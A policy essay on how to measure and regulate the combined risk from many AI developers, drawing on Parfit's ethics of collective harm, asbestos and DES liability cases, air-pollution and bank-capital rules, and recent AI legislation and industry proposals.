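Factory owners, employers, drug makers and banks have often been able to say, sometimes truthfully, that their own part in a harm was negligible. Philosophers disagree about whether this excuses them. Courts and regulators have had to decide case by case, usually using a measure other than how much difference one party made.

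### Acts that make no difference alone

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither shooter makes things worse. If we judged each act only by its own effects, neither shooter would have done wrong, which Parfit finds absurd.

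Without a limit, the principle would also blame Fred Astaire, since the man would have lived if both killers and Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If three developers release equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one, that group is all three. The definition is ambiguous when several groups qualify. If the attacker needs two of the three models, any two developers could prevent the attack by withdrawing theirs, and it is unclear which pair is responsible.

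Parfit also considers harms that are too small to notice. In his best-known example, each of a thousand torturers used to cause one victim severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as he used to.

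He treats tiny probabilities the same way. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, and engineers ignore risks that small. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each, they would run that risk a million times in ten days, with about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

It doesn't follow that each person should count an equal share of the total as their own doing. Parfit describes four people who can save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth who could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. If the fifth joins, an equal share of the credit is twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, and the ten people elsewhere die. The Shapley split can mislead a developer acting alone in the same way.

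### The reply that nothing would have changed

A critic can answer that if an act changes nothing, its effects cannot make it wrong. Parfit later accepted much of this. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote of his appeal to sets of acts that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the two killers acted wrongly together, but that neither acted wrongly individually if we judge only by results.

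The killers are still to blame on this view, because Parfit judges blame by what people had reason to expect. If neither knew that the other was about to shoot, each expected to kill. If they agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, since that made it likely that the other would shoot. A developer that releases a dangerous model without knowing that a rival is about to do the same is like a killer who didn't know about the other. A developer whose plans encourage a rival to release one too is close to a killer who agreed to shoot.

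The case is hard when each person is certain, without any agreement, that the other will act. Parfit then finds nothing wrong with the effects of either act, though the motives may still deserve blame. If there is even a slight chance that others will hold back, and holding back requires no sacrifice, he thinks each person should hold back. If it does require a sacrifice, each needs to know what the others will do. Developers are usually in this last position, because safeguards take money and time.

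Parfit still believed that each torturer adds a little real pain, even if no victim can notice it, and that this adds up to a great deal across a thousand victims. He therefore distinguished contributions that add up from contributions that replace one another, which matches the earlier distinction between independent hazards and perfect substitutes. A developer with its own 1% chance of losing control of a model is like a torturer, while one that offers attackers help they can already get is like the second gunman.

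Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a similar case in which smoke from thousands of factories spreads so widely that nobody breathes more than one molecule from any of them. Together the factories make people ill, yet each owner can apparently say that one molecule harms nobody. Kagan thinks the owners are factually wrong and that individual acts in such cases do make a difference. One way to defend this view is to suppose that illness begins at some number of molecules. Any factory might supply the molecule that brings the total to that number, so each causes some expected harm. Budolfson (2019), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this defence, partly because people can often be fairly sure that their own act will not trigger any such threshold.

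Even if Kagan is right about the factories, his argument doesn't cover people who would be replaced if they refused. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist offered a job working on chemical weapons. If he refuses, another chemist will certainly take the job and do equivalent research, so his decision has no effect on the world even though his work has a large one. George might even argue that his replacement would do something more dangerous, which is close to Anthropic's argument that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

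Venkatesh finds the same pattern in the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that improved its workers' conditions would lose orders to a harsher rival. He thinks the solution is probably political and collective, and that moral theory would have to change to account for it.

The reply therefore excuses a developer only if another would certainly and completely replace it, and Williams and colleagues' conditions for misuse suggest that this is rare. Even then, it excuses only that developer's decision, and the group's conduct is still open to criticism. In both 1984 and 1988, Parfit held that people can act wrongly together, and either version of his view supports a rule that binds everyone in the group.

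### What courts and regulators count

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, which is a marginal test of a past event. The test favours defendants who add to a risk that is already high. Lord Salmon, a British judge, gave an example in 1973. Suppose workers face a 52% risk of a skin disease even with proper washing facilities, and a 90% risk if their employer negligently provides none. The employer could escape liability, because any given worker would probably have fallen ill anyway.

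The table lists five alternatives to judging each party only by the difference it made. The last column gives the closest existing equivalent in AI.

| Field | Quantity | Who measures it | How they divide the total | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos cancer claims, UK | Exposure due to each employer's negligence | Judges | Each employer owes the full sum and can reclaim part from the others | Records of which models an attacker used |
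| Claims over the drug DES, California | Each maker's share of sales | Judges and juries | By share of sales | Number of users, a poor guide to harm |
| Air pollution, US | Rise in pollution since a fixed date | Permit applicants, under official supervision | First come, first served, up to a cap | Pre-AI baselines, without a cap or common unit |
| Bank capital, worldwide | Total lending, and each large bank's share of global activity | Bank supervisors | More capital for all banks in a boom, and always more for the largest | Company risk reports that nobody can add up |
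| Railways, Europe | Danger of a new system compared with existing ones | Railway companies and safety authorities | No division | Post-AI baselines |

### Several negligent employers

Asbestos causes almost all cases of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. Many victims had worked for several employers who all negligently let them breathe asbestos dust. The disease might have started with a single fibre or with many, and doctors could not tell whose dust was responsible. Each employer could therefore argue that nobody had proved the victim would have stayed healthy without its negligence.

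The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected this defence in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). It was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for a cancer it had not caused, but thought it a much greater injustice to leave the victims with nothing. He limited the exception to cases where, among other conditions, the employers had broken their duty, asbestos at work was the only plausible cause, and scientists could not identify the source.

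In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer pay only in proportion to the risk it had added, so victims lost part of their compensation whenever an employer had gone out of business. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma with the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one negligent employer. That employer can then seek contributions from the others. In 2016 the Court of Appeal extended the Fairchild exception to lung cancer. The Act doesn't cover lung cancer, so each employer in those cases still pays only its share.

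In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held Greif liable for the whole of the claim over Enid Costello's cancer, although her work for the company had raised her exposure to asbestos by only 18% above what she breathed from the general environment. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, there was about a 15% chance (18/118) that Greif's dust caused the cancer. The court rejected Greif's argument that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure, which would have made it the probable cause.

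The exception does not cover every case with several possible causes. In an earlier case, a premature baby went blind, and the cause might have been excess oxygen that hospital staff negligently gave or any of four other conditions. The House of Lords refused to hold the hospital liable. Lord Bingham later explained that a court can treat added risk as a cause when a single harmful agent is involved, but not when any of several different agents may equally have done the damage. An attack planned with two similar chatbots would fit the asbestos cases better than an attack that might have relied on a chatbot, a textbook or an accomplice.

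Williams and colleagues apply the asbestos example to AI companies. They imagine a worker exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his disease. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would not have prevented the disease, but they note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold each one liable. They add that a full legal analysis is beyond the scope of their brief.

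Their example differs from Fairchild, where the harm may well have depended on one employer's dust but the victims couldn't prove it. In the five mines, everyone knows that no single mine's precautions would have helped, as with Parfit's two killers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, addresses the simplest version of this problem by counting each of two acts as a cause if either alone would have done the harm at the same time.

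A developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker therefore can't count on the rival's model as a defense in court. The victim would still have to show that the developer broke a duty of care, and the developer could argue that it followed industry practice.

### Claims by market share

DES is a synthetic hormone that US doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages until 1971. It caused cancers and precancerous growths in some of the daughters of women who took it, and these appeared ten or more years after birth. By then the daughters usually could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. One daughter, Judith Sindell, sued eleven of the roughly 200 manufacturers that had sold the drug.

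California already had an exception for this kind of uncertainty. In a 1948 case, two hunters had negligently fired towards a man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. Each hunter had to prove that his shot had not caused the injury or pay damages. In that case both possible culprits were in court, but the company that harmed Sindell might not have been among those she sued. She also argued that the companies had acted together, since they relied on each other's tests. The judges replied that companies in many industries copy each other, and that this did not amount to a common plan.

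In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the majority of the Supreme Court of California considered the shares of sales held by makers of the drug DES, rather than the number of makers. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made about 90% of the DES on the market. If so, there was only a 10% chance that the company responsible for her injuries was missing from a case against that group. A woman who sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug could therefore recover damages, with each maker paying in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that harmed her. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

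Suppose 1,000 women each have a claim worth $1 million, and a company sold 10% of the pills. It probably harmed about 100 of them and so caused $100 million of damage. If it pays 10% of every claim, it also pays $100 million in total, so across all the cases it pays for roughly the harm it did. In any single case, though, as Justice Richardson objected in his dissent, a company could have to pay even when it was much more likely than not that it had done nothing to the woman suing.

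The Supreme Court of California decided in 1985 that a single company with 10% of the market did not have a substantial share. In 1988 it confirmed that each company owes only its own portion of the damages, so victims bear the portions of companies they cannot sue. Courts in Illinois and Iowa rejected market-share liability altogether. New York's highest court went further than California's in 1989. It held companies liable in proportion to their share of national sales, even if they could prove they had not made a particular woman's pills, because they had still contributed to the total risk.

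Market-share liability works for the drug DES because every company used the same formula, so a company's share of sales approximates its share of the harm. The method fits AI less well because models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and developers of open-weight models have no complete record of who uses them. However, a developer that says its model adds no risk because rivals offer the same thing is describing its product much as the judges described DES, so evidence for that claim also strengthens the case for holding it liable by market share.

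Compensation also depends on whether defendants can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that a company whose possible damages far exceed its assets has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. He proposes that governments require the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. This insurer would bear the combined losses, so it would have a reason to find out whether the developers' models could fail at the same time. Trout has an interest in the idea because he works for a company that specialises in insuring AI. He acknowledges that insurance can also make companies less careful.

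### A cap on the total rise in air pollution

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. The US Clean Air Act has a programme that works much as a cap on aggregate risk would, covering areas where the air already meets national standards. Regulators record an area's pollution at a starting date and allow only a fixed rise, or increment, above it. For fine particles, the yearly average may rise by up to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas and up to 1 in the largest national parks. A company that wants to build a large plant must model its own pollution together with that of other new sources and show that the total rise stays within the limit.

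Suppose ten companies each plan a plant that would add 0.5 micrograms at the same place. The first eight use up the 4 micrograms allowed. The ninth must find a way to cut its own pollution or someone else's, even though its plant would add no more than the first.

In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped requiring plants in most areas to model the combined pollution if they added less than 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter to the yearly average. Fourteen plants that each added 0.29 could together have exceeded the limit without any of them having to model the combined pollution.

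The environmental group Sierra Club challenged the exemption in court. The EPA conceded that the exemption's wording left regulators no discretion to demand a full count where an area was already close to its limit. In January 2013 a federal appeals court struck down that part of the rule in *Sierra Club v. EPA*, without deciding whether the agency could lawfully write a better exemption. The EPA recommended new small-impact levels in 2018 as guidance that regulators could choose not to follow. Sierra Club sued again, and in 2020 the same court dismissed the case because the guidance was not a final decision that it could review.

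A safety framework that exempts any model adding little to what is already available closely resembles the EPA's first exemption, but it lacks an increment to cap the total increase in risk.

The air-quality programme also has a weakness that would be worse for AI. The first companies to arrive can use up the whole allowance, so a careful newcomer may get nothing. An old plant can make room for a new one by cleaning up or closing, but a developer of an open-weight model could never give back its share.

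### Banks since the financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors mostly checked whether each bank could survive its own losses. The crisis showed that banks that looked sound separately could fail together, because they held similar assets, lent to one another and all tried to sell at once. Governments then created new bodies to monitor the whole financial system, such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the US and the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England.

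The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, also agreed on two extra layers of capital, the money that shareholders lose before depositors do. One applies to the world's most important banks, which must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Supervisors score each bank on its size, its links to other institutions, its complexity, its cross-border business and how hard it would be to replace. Most of the score depends on the bank's share of the world total, so no bank's score would rise if every large bank doubled its activity.

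The other layer can rise when lending across a country grows unusually fast. Under the committee's guide, supervisors should consider raising it once total credit relative to the size of the economy is more than 2 percentage points above its long-run trend. The layer normally reaches its maximum of 2.5% when the gap reaches 10 points. Every bank with loans in that country then needs more capital, even if its own lending hasn't changed. No safeguard in AI depends on aggregate risk as closely as this one does.

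Bank supervisors also face the problem of the moving baseline. If credit grows slowly for decades, the trend rises with it and the gap between them may stay small. National authorities also decide whether to act on the signal, and by the end of 2025 the US Federal Reserve had never set this layer of capital above zero.

Banks report their loans and their debts to each other in common formats, so supervisors can add them up and simulate one shock hitting every bank. AI regulators lack this kind of information because developers don't publish comparable risk estimates.

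### Railways and the direction of comparison

Marginal tests are common in other industries. A well-known one in European rail, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), requires engineers who introduce a new system to show that it is no more dangerous overall than comparable systems already in service. Williams and colleagues cite this principle as a precedent for marginal risk, but find AI companies' use of competitors as a baseline unusual. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

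The railway test uses good existing practice as its baseline, so each safer system can raise the standard for the next. For example, if existing lines caused 2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, a new line would have to do no worse. If it achieved 1.5, engineers might have to match that figure next time. A competitor clause can only lower the standard, because its baseline is a careless rival.

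The rail principle still doesn't limit the total, since ten new lines can each be as safe as the old ones and together cause more deaths. The European railway standard EN 50126 also describes a German principle that addresses this. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among children aged 5 to 15. It assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allows each system one-twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

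The same method could give each AI developer a portion of an accepted total, but somebody would first have to choose that total.

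## Rules that assess one developer and rules that could assess the total

No AI law yet sets a total level of risk that society accepts, so regulators have no total to divide among developers, as air-pollution and railway rules do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on instead requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks assess each developer separately, so a law that relies on them does too.

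### California's Senate Bill 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The California law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one must publish basic information about the model when releasing it and report serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

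Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, a risk is catastrophic if a developer's model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

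This definition leaves out much of aggregate risk. Ten developers make ten separate assessments, and the law doesn't require anyone to combine them. The definition also doesn't cover harm that accumulates over many incidents. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 break-ins that cost $5 million each. The total damage is $5 billion, but no single incident is close to the $1 billion threshold. The attacks of autumn 2026 look more like this than like one catastrophe, and people directed many of them, so they fit the definition even less.

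California's law uses a stricter baseline than several developers do. A developer may disregard information that people can already find in much the same form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a search engine or textbook. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, C's developer could not disregard the information C gives attackers just because B gives it too. Microsoft's framework counts open-weight models among the available alternatives, so a model could pass Microsoft's test and still pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

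The legal baseline can still move if someone posts a chatbot's answers on an ordinary website. It also applies only to information. A developer whose AI agent can break into computers might argue that it doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack when attackers could have used a rival's agent. It is unclear how a court would treat that argument.

The law does little to restrict competitor clauses. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so a company that lowers its safeguards under such a clause in its framework is still complying. If it rewrites the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that truthfully reports a small marginal risk does not violate that ban.

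California's Office of Emergency Services collects summaries from large developers of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. From January 2027 the office must also publish a yearly report that combines the incidents it has reviewed. But the law doesn't require the summaries to use a common unit, and three of the four kinds of incident it lists require actual harm. Ten developers that each pose a small risk and have had no incidents would add nothing to the yearly report.

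The legislature anticipated part of this problem. It wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Developers that fall outside

The table applies California's thresholds to four hypothetical companies.

| Developer | Computing operations it used | Yearly revenue | Main duties |
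|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 10^27 | $30 billion | All, including a safety framework |
| New open-weight developer | 3 × 10^26 | $100 million | Basic model information and incident reports |
| Efficient near-frontier developer | 8 × 10^25 | $1 billion | None |
| Company that adapts the open-weight model to laboratory work | 10^23 | $600 million | None |

The law doesn't cover the adapting company because it applies only to developers that use the required computing power themselves. The law's definitions don't mention where a developer is based, but California would struggle to enforce its rules against a foreign company with no assets in the state.

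The threshold of 10^26 operations stays fixed while developers learn to do more with less computing power. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, puts today's leading models at about 10^27 operations. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer could match those models with 10^26 operations in a little over three years. If it falls to a third every year, a developer could do so in about two years. Training on the outputs of a leading developer's model could reduce that time.

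From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The law tells it to keep them aimed at frontier developers and, for the heaviest duties, at well-resourced ones. The instructions therefore don't encourage the department to include near-frontier developers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states require the harm to come from a single incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. An auditor with several clients might notice that they all rely on the same argument about rivals, but each audit covers only one company.

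*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way to produce evidence while the technology changes quickly. Under this approach, companies design their own practices and public bodies check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide which companies to cover. That choice matters for aggregate risk because nobody can add up risks from developers that don't have to report them.

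The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, did not require harm to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Regulators could therefore have counted the damage from many attacks together. But the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could have overridden the state laws on frontier developers.

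### Europe's comparisons with other models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's and would cover the efficient near-frontier developer in the table. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which compares models with one another in two places.

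The code lets a developer do less, for example by going without outside evaluators, if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well, which usually means it built the model itself or can inspect the weights. In most cases, these conditions prevent a developer from using a careless rival's model to justify doing less. They don't limit total risk, because ten models can each be as safe as an accepted one and still carry ten independent risks.

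For security, the code uses a post-AI baseline. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is sound as far as theft goes, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. But one strong open release can exempt many developers' models at once. The test also compares general capability, and a model that trails overall might still be better at biology, in which case stealing it would give an attacker something new.

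### Ten developers who each tell the truth

To compare other designs, suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards whenever a model raises the chance of catastrophe by at least two percentage points. Suppose also that there are ten developers and that the risk without AI is zero.

| Situation | Total risk from all ten | Added by the tenth model to the other nine | Added by the tenth model to a world without AI |
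|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hazards, each with a 1% risk | 9.6% | 0.9 points | 1 point |
| Interchangeable models, each with a 5% risk | 5% | 0 points | 5 points |
| Substitutes, each half a point riskier than the last | 5% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

If each developer compares its model with the riskiest one already released, only the first of the ten interchangeable models triggers the rule. The other nine pass, and so do all the stepwise models. If developers compare against a pre-AI baseline instead, all ten interchangeable models trigger the rule, as do the stepwise ones from the fourth onward. The separate hazards still don't trigger it, although they create the largest total risk, because the comparison doesn't account for the number of developers.

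#### Fixed baselines

Measuring a pre-AI baseline requires trials in which the control group doesn't use AI. Such trials are increasingly hard to arrange, and few small firms could pay for them.

The rule may also protect established companies. In the interchangeable case, a newcomer would have to buy safeguards that would not lower the total unless the other nine developers bought them too. Regulators could reduce this burden by letting a small developer rely on published tests of another model that is at least as capable as its own. Foreign open-weight developers could ignore the rule, though regulators could still test their models against the same baseline.

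#### Reports of absolute risk

Regulators could also require every developer to report its absolute risk, as Anthropic now does voluntarily. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. InfoQ reports that the first would make companies assess risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally. These assessments would also cover unreleased models.

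For separate hazards, a regulator would then have ten reports of a 1% risk. To combine them into a total, it would need the reports to cover the same harms over the same period, and an honest account of any causes the developers' risks share. A developer can also report in good faith and be wrong, as Anthropic was about its biological filters. The duty takes up a small firm's staff time and may require it to pay an auditor, while a foreign developer may have no duty to report.

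#### A public estimate of the total

Some public body would have to compare the reports. In the US, that would most likely be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office for AI. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their own successors. The bill would give CAISI a view of the whole industry, but only for this one ability. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

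Estimating total risk would require much more information, including how many people use each model, how often safeguards fail and what models can do in combination. Foreign developers of open-weight models couldn't easily avoid assessment, because anyone can download and test their models, as US and British evaluators did with Kimi K3. Closed foreign models and unreleased ones would be much harder to assess. Small firms would pay little, since the office would do most of the work.

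CAISI may not have the means to carry out such assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a plan that would make government purchases of AI depend on them. It warns that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and that the office needs the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

The estimate would be rough even if the office had a good budget. If the office estimated the total at between 1% and 10%, it could not credibly enforce a 5% limit. It could still give every developer the same baseline and, by keeping its method constant, show whether the total was rising.

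#### Caps on the total and caps on ability

A shared cap would block a developer whose model brought total risk above an agreed limit, however much or little that model added by itself. It would detect all three situations in the table. It would need the estimate just described and a way to allot shares. A first-come rule like the one for air pollution would favour the current leaders.

The November proposals would limit the ability of the most advanced models, which is easier to observe. Amodei's fifth principle would block a company from training or deploying a model past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety improves, and a developer would have to demonstrate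 sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

A cap on ability works well for interchangeable models, because the most dangerous one determines the total risk. It also stops a series of stepwise increases at whichever step reaches the cap. It doesn't control the total risk from separate hazards, since ten developers can all stay just below the cap.

Everyone would have to measure ability in the same way. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. InfoQ gives his figures for its logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He reported that a model at about 0.76 had helped solve a series of open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the actual next piece of text a probability of about 40%, and the newer model about 47%.

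Perplexity allows comparison between different companies' models, provided that they are all tested on the same text and no company trains on it. But it mainly reflects pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. A limit on perplexity might therefore have allowed nearly all the hacking skill that Kimi K3.1 Pro gained from further reinforcement learning.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's article, calls the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is an overstatement if companies really stop at a threshold until they meet a milestone. But OpenAI's limits move, so their strength depends on who decides that safety has improved enough.

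If a US limit outlasted US companies' lead over China, Chinese companies could exceed it and publish the weights. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Amodei's essay, relays his view that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Amodei therefore combines his proposal with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on remote access to data centres, and measures against distillation.

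A cap on model capabilities would protect leading developers from competition less than Anthropic's critics suggest, because it would hold the leaders back while followers caught up. Requiring expensive safeguards would protect the leaders more if smaller firms could not afford to demonstrate them.

#### Approval before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

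| Bill | Who tests | Standard for release | Further measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None as strong as the other two bills' |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval of each advanced model | Amounts to a licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, also for internal use | Limits on growth in capabilities; liability; emergency orders |

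Whether such a system would detect the combined risk from the ten developers depends on what the regulator has to assess. If it assesses whether each model is unacceptably dangerous on its own, all ten may pass. If it assesses whether the total risk would be unacceptable after each model's release, it may refuse the eighth or ninth. Nothing in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues suggests that any of the bills requires regulators to assess the total.

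The SAFE AI draft comes closest, because it would let CAISI make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could apply such bounds to all leading companies at once, so none of them would fall behind the others by obeying. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, enough time for about six more Moonshot models at its recent pace of one every three months.

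Licences can't recall published weights or stop people from downloading a foreign model. They may also not cover models that companies never release. The SAFE AI draft would close that gap by having models tested before internal use.

Going through an approval process takes money and staff, so all these bills could favour large firms. Legislators usually respond by exempting small ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the top. The original version based its higher tiers on what a company and its affiliates had spent on AI over 36 months, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A spending test can cover a well-funded newcomer with almost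 no revenue, like the open-weight developer in the earlier table.

Sacks criticizes the opposite choice, made in an example bill that Anthropic circulated. The bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and counts computing power cumulatively, including later training. Sacks argues that a start-up that adapts an open-weight model of that size could face audits, embedded evaluators and the risk of a court-ordered suspension. His objection to the burden is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a light duty to register a model and submit standard test results. A law that counted many developers but restricted only a few would serve both aims better than a single threshold.

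Anthropic's draft bill also shows how a narrow legal test can leave out aggregate risk. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A developer whose model matched existing models could argue that the threat would exist without its model.

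Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei's November principles go further, since they would let the government stop both training and deployment.

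A state could still lower its own thresholds to cover near-frontier developers, because none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

#### Waiting periods

Amodei's fourth principle would make Anthropic's voluntary wait a legal requirement for any company with a "significantly more capable" model. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it. Companies could use the new model immediately for safety and security work.

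A waiting period requires no estimate of any company's marginal risk and would apply to every company in the same way, whether the total risk is 1% or 10%. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, it could use each one for up to 120 days of work on the next. A 60-day wait would cut that to 60 days, a 90-day wait to 30, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait to 106.

The rule would address competitive pressure among leading companies but not the spread of capable models, because a company could sell or publish its model during the wait. Regulators would have to define "significantly more capable" and find out how a company uses its own systems. Evaluators with access like an employee's could find out about internal use, but a foreign developer would have no reason to give them that access. The rule would not burden small firms if it covered only companies at or near the frontier, as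 Amodei intends.

The wait would also take away some of the leaders' advantage. A supporter quoted by InfoQ compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which matter most when a reaction is at risk of running away. If the danger proved small, the wait would do little harm.

#### Promises that depend on other firms

Companies could also promise restraint if their rivals do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this can work if each firm sees what the other is doing. Pachocki proposes that the leading developers agree not to pass a set level of capability until monitoring reaches a clear milestone.

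In September 2026, Amodei made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He would use embedded evaluators to verify these promises, and notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law is one likely obstacle, as Felstead warned.

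In autumn 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. In the Paris Call that November, six countries and ten companies promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported, but set no common risk limits. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign the Call.

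The Accord will put an auditor in each of six companies, which could help if the auditors compare results. The Paris Call's shared alerts could reveal a failure that several developers have in common, but only after it happens. Neither agreement makes one company's restraint depend on another's, and neither includes the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. In the example of ten developers, four or more could stay outside the agreements. Amodei concludes that promises aren't enough, because a single company that abandons its safeguards can endanger the public even if the rest are careful.

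In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to companies setting the pace of AI development. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked for a slowdown. If the leading companies set limits together, they may choose ones that suit themselves. Small firms can stay out of such an agreement without penalty, but they then have no say in standards that legislators may later make compulsory.

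#### Shared liability

Liability is unusual among these designs because it can make developers account for the total risk without anyone estimating it. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage and must pay for it in full. Each then faces an expected cost of $1 billion, and together they face $10 billion, which equals the total expected damage. Each developer would have reason to spend up to $1 billion to remove its own risk, however small that risk looked beside the others'.

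This fails, as Trout warned, if the company can't pay. A developer with $5 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is only $50 million. The compulsory insurance Trout proposed would help, but a small firm might not be able to afford a premium that a large one could easily pay.

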